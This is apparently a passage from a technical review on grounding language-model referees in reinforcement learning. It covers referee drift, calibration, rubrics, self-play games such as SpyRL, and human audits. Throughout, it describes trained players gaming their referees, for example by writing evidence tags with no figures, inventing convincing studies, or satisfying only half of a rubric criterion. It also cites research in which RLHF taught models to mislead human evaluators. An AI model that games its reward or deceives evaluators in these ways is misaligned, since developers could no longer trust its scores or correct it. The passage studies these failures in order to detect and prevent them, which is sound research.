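log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

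Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the referee, δ how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ_c how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. If a summary is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, and the referee's severity then falls by 1, a 4 becomes about 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

Referees must score some of the same texts because quality and severity appear in the formula only as the difference θ − ρ. If referee 9 reads only player 9's essays, adding 1 to the quality of all those essays and 1 to the referee's severity leaves every prediction the same. The scores then can't distinguish good essays under a strict referee from weaker essays under a lenient one. If two referees also score the same fixed set of anchor essays, the difference between their scores on that set measures the difference in their severity.

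In the invented example, suppose the anchor essays average 5.0 under referee 1 and 7.0 under referee 9. Subtracting this 2.0-point difference from player 9's score of 7.5 gives 5.5 on referee 1's scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses this tradition of measurement to examine how language models score essays, including how severe they are and how stable their scoring is between versions.

### When a single correction fails

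Subtracting one number assumes that the change in the referee shifted every essay's score by the same amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A simple correction fitted to at least 40 proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But even a correction fitted to a main pool of 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

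The newer version of Gemma scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the older version did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. Adding the same number to every score would therefore increase the error for one of these groups.

The newer Mistral model wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no correction to the scores can rank those proposals.

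Zhang and Yang therefore propose a test of about 200 anchor readings before switching referees. The test first checks whether the scores are still spread out, then whether the order of the anchors has changed more than it does when one version scores them twice. A developer should correct the average only if both checks pass. Zhang and Yang studied cases where one released model replaced another, so a referee that trains with its players may change in other ways.

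### Watching for drift during training

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to detect changes in a referee that continuously scores a product's output. At regular intervals, the current referee rescores the anchors, which are texts with fixed human labels. Because the texts never change, a systematic change in their scores must come from the referee.

In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on each criterion by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new texts, Li's method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 texts, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each task.

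Repeated checking can also cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when repeated on 20 independent samples. Li found that repeating a common test after each new anchor score gave false alarms in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the referee has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the referee hasn't changed, the odds are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 and triggers an alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often the developer looks. Li ran ten such series, one in each direction for each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%. In the experiment, the false alarm rate was 3%.

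Anchors can still miss drift that affects only new kinds of text. If no anchor essay contains an invented study, the referee could start giving two extra points to essays that do, and no anchor's score would change. A developer can reduce this risk by adding some of the players' latest essays to the anchor set each round while keeping the old anchors. Li also assumes that the human labels remain valid, which may not hold if readers' tastes change.

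### An answer key behind the referee's back

When some tasks have known answers, a developer can record the correct result for every training text without using it in the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this throughout training in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their player was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and their referee was a 26-billion-parameter model from their company. The referee read each solution to a mathematics problem and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without access to the answer key.

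They designed the referee's scores to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. They asked each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and then adjusted the probability p:

r = σ(a × log[p/(1 − p)] + b).

They set a and b using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept both fixed. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of about 0.71.

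Training ran for 100 GRPO steps and produced 25,600 solutions. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct solutions throughout, so a rise in the reward reflected a similar rise in accuracy. The table gives accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems after runs that differed only in their rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
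| Same base model, ordinary judging | 75.5% |
| Calibrated referee | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward matters because Qwen models sometimes improve in mathematics under almost any reward. Here the random reward gave no clear gain, so the calibrated referee's verdicts seem to have caused the improvement. However, the calibrated referee's lead over ordinary judging could be due to chance.

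The referee's calibration didn't hold on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the player usually failed, the referee gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9–10% as the player trained, so the player apparently hadn't learned to exploit the referee.

These results come from one run per reward, only on mathematics, with a referee about 15 times the player's size. The training may also have been too short for exploitation to appear, since it took several hundred steps to appear in some players in *Checking the Checkers*.

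An average difference can also hide errors that cancel out, as the judge–truth gap does, so developers should track the false-positive rate too.

In essay training, a program could check quotations and figures against their sources, or the developer could mix in questions with known answers. But players may improve on what the program checks and get worse at everything else. And even if a referee is reliable on arithmetic problems, players can still exploit it on essays.

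### A referee outside the training

A held-out referee can judge any kind of text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the training referee's verdicts every 25 steps, using the same rubrics. The paper measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. On science questions, this share rose from 63% to 75% when GPT-4o-mini was the training referee. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 19% and 28%.

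A separate medical benchmark supported the panel's results. With GPT-4o-mini as the referee, the player's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the score was still rising at the end.

The paper also describes a warning sign that needs no other referee. The player writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer calculates how much less probable those answers would be if the player had not seen the rubric. This difference shrinks as the player learns to satisfy the rubric unaided. With GPT-4o-mini as the referee, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But this measure can show only that the player has stopped learning from the rubric, which may itself be poor.

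### *Who Grades the Grader?*

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume the referee will change and need repair. Their player is a frozen Claude Opus 4.7 that improves by collecting written instructions, called skills. Their referee combines small detectors, each for one fault, such as a program that crashes or a claim without a source. The system adds detectors when it finds new faults and removes detectors that don't help.

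It chooses among possible combinations with the score

A_labelled × (A_unlabelled)^w − λC.

A_labelled is agreement with the labels on ten examples, five good and five bad. A referee that approves everything agrees with only five of these labels, which lowers its score. A_unlabelled is agreement with the detectors' majority verdict on many other outputs, C is the number of parts in the combination, and w and λ are constants. The anchor is a locked test set that is never used in training.

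In Python programming, the players gained 106% as much as they would have with unit tests. In database queries, they gained 110% as much as they would have with an official answer check. With only 40 test tasks in each area, both figures are consistent with no difference. In report writing, which had no answer key, they gained 88% as much as they would have with an existing rubric.

Players also exploited the rubric in the report-writing experiment. The rubric counted tags that linked figures to evidence, and players learned to write a tag in place of the figure. At the worst point, about 30% of tags had no figure beside them. The rubric's score had risen, but an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs it decided.

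Zhang and colleagues added a detector for missing figures, and the share of empty tags fell to about 1%. The outside judge still marked down the new reports because it treated the tags the task required as formatting errors. Zhang and colleagues then explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same reports again. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which it preferred the trained player's report to the original.

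| | Judge with general instructions | Judge told the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

This is a small player-by-referee table with actual data. The second column shows that the repair improved the reports, and comparing the columns shows how much the judge's instructions mattered. From the first column alone, the developer might have concluded that the repair had failed.

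In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the referee to the labelled examples. In all three runs on report writing, the referee came to approve 94–100% of what it graded. The players still improved about as much on the locked tests, probably because practice helped even without useful grading. Improvement in the players therefore doesn't show that the referee works, so the two need separate tests.

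The player's weights never changed in these experiments, which limited the tricks it could learn. The outside judge was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some of the player's preferences.

### Old players against new ones

Matches between saved versions of a player can reveal whether training is going in circles. In the first section's example, the player's essay style moves from A to C to B and back to A, and each new version beats the one before it. But the third version wins only 30% of its matches against the first, and the fourth wins 50% because it has returned to the first version's style.

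A developer can detect this by having every saved player compete with every other. *ShuttleArena* (2026) does so in a simulated badminton game, where later players usually but not always beat earlier ones. Each pair played 200 rallies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when the players are evenly matched. After 200 matches, an essay writer with a true win rate of 55% would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that is only as good as its opponent.

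Essays have no rules for deciding a winner, as badminton rallies do, so a match between them needs a judge. If the training referee is that judge, a new player may beat all the old ones by exploiting the referee's errors. Someone else should judge these matches, and people are often the best choice.

### Readers, length and variety

In a blind comparison, readers see two essays on the same prompt in random order, without knowing which player wrote which. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Readers' standards can also drift over months, so some pairs should be repeated in later rounds.

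Readers can also miss faults. Zhou cites research in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators. If players invent convincing studies, readers who don't check the sources may prefer the essays that cite them. A blind comparison only shows which essay people like, so the essays also need to be fact-checked.

Length and variety are easy to track, but neither measures quality. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers became shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught them. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the average solution grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the calibrated referee and to 1,049 with the answer key, so the extra length came with real improvement. Variety may fall because players have stopped writing badly, or stay high while they invent a different study for every essay. A sudden change in either length or variety is a reason to read a sample of the essays.

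### When both referees share a bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a referee's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging over many essays removes most of the noise. Between two rounds, the scores from a training referee and a held-out referee then change by

training score: ΔQ + ΔB_train
held-out score: ΔQ + ΔB_held-out,

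where ΔQ is the change in quality and ΔB the change in how much each referee overrates the essays.

Suppose players learn to cite made-up studies, which lowers the true quality of their essays by 0.5 points. The training referee overrates the new essays by 2.0 points more than the old ones, and the held-out referee by 1.5 points more, so the scores they give rise by 1.5 and 1.0 points. A developer might conclude that two thirds of the gain in the training referee's score was real, although the essays got worse.

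Comparing the two referees doesn't reveal the mistake, because subtracting one change from the other cancels the 1.5 points of bias they share and leaves only ΔB_train − ΔB_held-out, which is 0.5. If the referees had exactly the same bias, both would show the same gain even if there were no real improvement. Model referees' errors are often correlated, so a developer can't assume that shared bias is rare. Giving both referees the same rubric makes it more likely, since neither will penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out.

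Disagreement between referees is more useful, because it shows that at least one referee's bias has changed. But it doesn't show which one, and the held-out referee may only be penalizing a harmless new style.

A developer who suspects that the referees reward invented studies can test this by adding one to some old essays and having both referees rescore them. If both referees' scores rise, neither set of scores can be used to tell whether players that invent studies are improving. However, this test works only for tricks the developer already suspects, and players may find others.

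## What can ground a model referee's verdicts?

If two referees share a bias, their verdicts can show progress while the essays get worse, and adding a third referee of the same kind may not help. A verdict is grounded when it depends on something the players can't change by writing differently, such as an answer the referee worked out beforehand, a source document, a program's result or a human reader's label. Some methods use only the referee's existing knowledge, while others need people to read essays in every round.

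### Writing down an answer first

In Zhou's self-play experiment, Qwen3-4B came to accept about 90% of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, although it could solve 93% of the same problems itself. Zhou therefore tested whether the model would judge better if it first produced its own answer.

| What the referee had to do | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|
| Score the player's answer | 90.6% |
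| Solve the problem, then score the answer, rejecting it if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer first, and accept only a match | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the player's answer, and accept only a match | 1.0% |

The two middle figures come from 128 questions and the others from the full test set. The second instruction also told the referee to solve the problem, but the player's answer still swayed it. When the referee had to write down its own answer first, nearly all of that influence disappeared, even though the referee could still see the player's answer. Zhou attributes this to the referee committing to an answer early, but the rule for accepting an answer also changed, from a score to an exact match.

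Under the matching rule, a wrong answer passes only if the referee makes the same mistake. If s is the referee's accuracy on the problems that the player got wrong, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s.

Zhou uses the referee's overall accuracy of 93%, which puts this ceiling at 7%. Even if all the referee's mistakes fell on the roughly 80% of problems the player got wrong, the ceiling would be only about 9%. The 71.9% rate in the second row is far higher, so the referee wasn't working independently of the player's answer.

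Zhou then used the blind solution as the training reward. Over two rounds in each of three runs, the referee accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method also prevented inflation with Gemma-3-12B as the player. However, the players' arithmetic accuracy stayed flat even without the false rewards.

The referee was unusually accurate relative to the player in the Qwen runs, although both were the same model. Zhou had turned off the player's reasoning, so the player was right about 20% of the time and the referee 93% of the time. In ordinary self-play their accuracy would be closer, and they would probably make more of the same mistakes, which a matching rule accepts.

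Having a referee commit to its own solution before judging may make it worse if it can't solve the task. In Zhou's programming test, the referee chose among 16 programs. Committing to a solution first lowered the judge–truth gap of an 8-billion-parameter referee from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised that of a 1.7-billion-parameter referee from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller referee's solutions were wrong.

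An essay question has no single correct answer for a referee to commit to. Two good essays on rent caps can reach opposite conclusions, and a referee that accepted only essays like its own would reward imitation. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a referee could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead.

### A game with a hidden answer

A game built around a writing task can have a right answer even when the task itself has none. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes SpyRL, a method that turns writing tasks into a version of the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five players get the same task, but one of them, the spy, gets a copy with part of the text missing. When the task is to summarise a government report, 20% of the report is missing. All five write a summary, read one another's and vote on who the spy is. The training program chose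 the spy, so it can check every vote.

A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they attract. If the spy gets m_u votes, informed writer j gets m_j, and the four informed writers average m̄, the rewards are

spy: −β(m_u − m̄)
informed writer j: (β/4)(m_u − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄),

where β and λ are constants. Suppose both are 1, and the spy gets three votes, one informed writer gets two and the others get none. The spy then earns −2.5, the suspected writer −0.875 and each of the other three 1.125, which add up to zero.

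The suspected writer loses reward even though it had the full report, so the grounding is limited. The program can verify the voters' reward, but the writers' reward still comes from the opinions of five model voters, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The voters are a co-evolving referee whose training labels are always correct, like a GAN discriminator's, but those labels record which writer lacked part of the text, not whose summary was worse.

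Votes seem to follow quality to some extent. In 100 summary games and 100 story games, GPT-4o gave lower ranks to the texts that attracted more votes. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they placed the SpyRL-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model above its untrained version for 80% of the prompts from one collection and 85% from another. This is some of the clearest human evidence that self-play can improve creative writing, although only one student judged each prompt and they judged the trained model only in its finished form.

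Winning the game doesn't always mean writing better. The spy does well by filling the gap with details that seem to come from the source. Both roles share the same weights, so training also rewards the model for inventing convincing details. This may be useful in fiction, but it's a serious fault in a summary of a government report. On such reports, the model's score for overlap with reference summaries rose from 30.2 to 36.7, but a few invented figures would hardly lower this score.

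It's also unclear how much of the improvement in stories came from the hidden spy, because the comparisons that removed the spy or froze the voters don't cover stories. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full game, but only to 71.6% without a spy and 72.3% with frozen voters.

A developer could use this game for the rent-cap essay by hiding part of a report on rents from one player. The voters could then learn to notice which essay lacks the hidden evidence, but the game has no label for whether an essay treats landlords and tenants fairly.

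### Rubrics and reference answers

A referee can also commit to a rubric before it reads the players' answers. In *SCOPE*, the referee writes the rubric from a hidden article, so it can't adjust the criteria to suit the answers. How much a rubric adds depends mostly on the information its writer had.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several sources of that information. A model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the players' answers. In the version that scores each criterion separately, the reward is

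r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each type. An essay that meets all of them except "avoids invented sources" gets 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. The invention therefore costs 0.31, but only if the referee notices it.

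Training results were better when GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The table compares this method with rating without a rubric, using scores from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What GPT-4o-mini had when rating answers | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
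| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer helped with or without a rubric. A rubric written without the reference answer did no better than showing the referee that answer with no rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues call the 0.3-point difference significant. When the model had a good answer to work from, its rubrics were about as useful as those written by people.

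GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also scored the main HealthBench results, so part of the gain could come from errors in its scoring. Training with rubrics also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to training with plain ratings. Scoring that test doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but the test covers science rather than health.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives reasons to be cautious about GPT-4o-mini in this role. In about 20% of its verdicts on science answers and 10% of those on medical answers, it credited a criterion that at least two of three stronger models rejected. The paper also sorts more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In another fifth, the answer merely dealt with the right topic. A player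 could therefore get credit for "gives the size of the rent increase and its source" by giving only the size. Splitting the criterion in two would prevent that mistake but not the other kinds.

Poorly chosen criteria can cause harm even when the referee applies them correctly. In the rubrics studied in the paper, about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that a claim was true. It's much easier to list what an essay should contain than every way it could mislead. After medical training with the stronger referee, model judges working without the rubric rated answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The paper doesn't claim to have proved that the imbalance in the rubrics caused these declines.

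Rubrics do help against some familiar biases. The test by Yu and colleagues, described in the first section, used 50 examples for each bias. These are the average accuracies of the nine judges.

| Misleading feature | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

The judges still chose the wrong answer in 22 to 30% of cases, and no player had trained to exploit them.

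### Keeping a rubric useful as players improve

Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects GRPO. *RuACT* (2026) shifts part of that criterion's weight to narrower criteria. A model proposes these from the question and the old criterion without seeing any answers, and the method keeps up to three that some but not all of the current answers meet.

This restores differences in reward but adds no outside information. Like *EVOLM*'s rubric writer, it could therefore adopt a criterion that rewards invented statistics.

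*MetaRubric* (2026) adds a safeguard that resembles Zhou's early commitment. A fixed panel uses the original criteria to judge answers kept out of training before it sees the proposed revision, so the revision can't influence the judgments used to assess it. But the panel consists of models, which may share the referee's mistakes.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a stronger test because it works with agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). It looks for new criteria that successful runs meet and failed runs don't. A developer could do the same for essays only with a trusted record of which essays had succeeded.

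### Borrowing checks from other tasks

A developer can help ground a referee's verdicts by mixing in tasks with outcomes that no model can alter, such as test results. In *SkillCoach* (2026), which trains agents to use written skills, a change to the rubric must improve the quality of the evidence behind the rubric's verdicts without lowering the score on a check based only on test results.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

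For essays, this depends on whether lessons from checkable tasks carry over, and the SpyRL experiments show that they may not. When Wang and colleagues tested a model they had trained on mathematics on creative writing, GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time. It preferred stories from a model trained on summaries over the untrained model's 59.1% of the time. Training on mathematics alone therefore seems to have made the stories worse, though mixing in writing tasks might have avoided this.

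A referee could fail to transfer in the same way. It may learn from mathematics to check every step, but still reward confident prose in an essay because none of its checked examples penalised doing so. Checkable tasks closer to essay judging, such as verifying that a quotation appears in a source, should help more than mathematics.

### Experts at the start

A written mathematical proof is more like an essay than a sum is, because there is no final answer for a program to match. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, grounded their referee of proofs in the judgment of mathematicians. The experts gave a sample of proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The referee learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, and its reward for the prediction was

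1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

The referee could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. So the experts also rated the referee's analyses, and a second referee learned from those ratings to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. When the second referee's rating became part of the first one's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second referee also measured that quality, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

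The player then trained against this referee. It had to write a proof and an honest assessment of it. For correctly formatted output, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The player could earn up to 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof if it admitted the flaws, but nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. To earn the full reward of 1, it had to write a complete proof and assess it correctly.

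Better proofs had subtler errors, which took experts longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The first referee analysed each new proof many times, and the second voted on whether the faults the first had reported were real. If the second referee's votes confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof got their score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment.

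Repeated analysis works well for errors that the referee sometimes notices. If one reading has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the referee always overlooks a certain kind of error, more readings won't help find it.

Experts also checked the final results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The gains in mathematics are therefore real, although these results required heavy computation. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem.

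Part of this method should work for essays. If a referee objects that a cited report doesn't contain a figure, a second referee can check the objection more easily than it could have found the fault itself. But having no faults is enough to make a proof correct, not to make an essay interesting. Experts also disagree more about essays than about proofs, so their initial scores would be a less reliable basis.

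### Correcting the referee with a small human sample

People can also check the referee throughout training by using a random sample of human labels to correct its acceptance rate, as in the earlier example with 100 essays. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the referee judges N essays and people judge a random n of them. Let f_i be 1 if the referee accepts essay i and h_i be 1 if the human reader does. The estimated share of essays that people would accept is

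(average of f over all N essays) + (average of h − f over the n sampled essays).

The first term uses the referee's many verdicts, and the second corrects its average error. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(h − f)/n.

With 10,000 essays, the first part is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. Suppose a developer has readers judge 200 essays from round one and 200 from round five and gets these invented results.

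| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Referee accepts, out of all 10,000 | 62% | 91% |
| Both accept | 104 | 110 |
| Only the referee accepts | 18 | 70 |
| Only the reader accepts | 12 | 6 |
| Neither accepts | 66 | 14 |

In round one, the average of h − f is (12 − 18)/200, or −3 points, so the corrected estimate is 59%. The variance of h − f is 30/200 − 0.03², or about 0.149. Dividing by 200 and adding the small first part gives 0.00077, whose square root is 0.028. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 5.4 points.

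In round five, the correction is (6 − 70)/200, or −32 points, so the corrected estimate is again 59%, with a margin of 7.3 points. The 29-point gain in the referee's verdicts disappears after the audit correction.

However, the audit couldn't have detected a small change, because the margin of error for the difference between the two rounds is √(5.4² + 7.3²), or about 9 points. Halving it would take four times as many labels.

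The example also shows how exploitation makes a referee less useful for measurement. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points in both rounds. Adding the referee's verdicts narrowed that margin in round one but slightly widened it in round five. A developer can avoid the loss by giving the verdicts less weight. Even with the best weight, the round-five verdicts would make the 200 labels only as informative as about 207, a gain well below the factor of two that Dorner and colleagues derived as a limit for weak referees.

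The sample must be random and come from the current essays, because the correction for round one would be badly wrong in round five. A fixed anchor set can't replace this sample. The developer could also use the labels to retrain the referee, much as a small sample of true labels helped in Sarr's toy experiment. But checking the retrained referee would require new labels, since it has already learned from the old ones.

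An audit corrects an average but not the individual verdicts. In round five, the developer knows that the referee wrongly accepts about a third of all essays, but doesn't know which ones outside the audited sample. If training continues with the same referee, those essays still earn rewards.

### When the human labels are wrong

The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the readers' labels, and players can learn to mislead people too. On this, Zhou cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which people did the judging that a model referee does in self-play.

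Suppose 60% of the essays in round one are good, and readers accept all of these and 10% of the bad ones. The acceptance rate in the audit would be 64%. By round five, only 55% are good, but the invented studies have become more convincing, so readers accept all the good essays and 40% of the bad ones. The acceptance rate would now be 55% + 18%, or 73%. It would have risen by 9 points while the share of good essays fell by 5. A larger sample would measure the acceptance rate more precisely but would not correct this error.

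Auditors therefore need time to look up sources, or a critic that points out doubtful claims, although a critic can also mislead them. Developers can test auditors with planted faults, as they can test model referees, but this only covers tricks that someone already suspects.

### Costs and gaps

| Method | Main cost | What it leaves ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Referee writes its own answer first | One extra solution per problem | Tasks with no single answer, and mistakes that the referee shares with players |
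| SpyRL | Five texts and five votes per game | Qualities that missing information doesn't affect |
| Rubric written from a reference | A good answer or source for every task, and a model to grade each text | Faults that the rubric omits, and criteria that depend on taste |
| Checkable tasks mixed in | Little, once the tests exist | Whether good results on those tasks carry over to essays |
| Expert scores and a second referee | Experts at the start, then many analyses of each text | Faults that neither referee notices |
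| Random human audits | New readings in every audited round | Individual rewards, and faults that readers miss |

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, grading stories with rubrics cost about $900 with GPT-4o and $200 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, while SpyRL needed no outside grader. SpyRL's stories won 56 to 59% of comparisons with stories from the Qwen-graded training and about 48 to 49% with those from the GPT-4o-graded training. GPT-4o usually judged the paper's comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its grades. A human audit of 200 essays at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours per round, not including time to look up sources.

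Developers can combine these methods so that each checks what it can. For an essay on rent caps, a program could confirm that the quotations are genuine, and a rubric based on a housing report could test whether the essay uses the evidence correctly. Readers could then focus on whether the argument is fair and worth reading, which the other methods can't establish.
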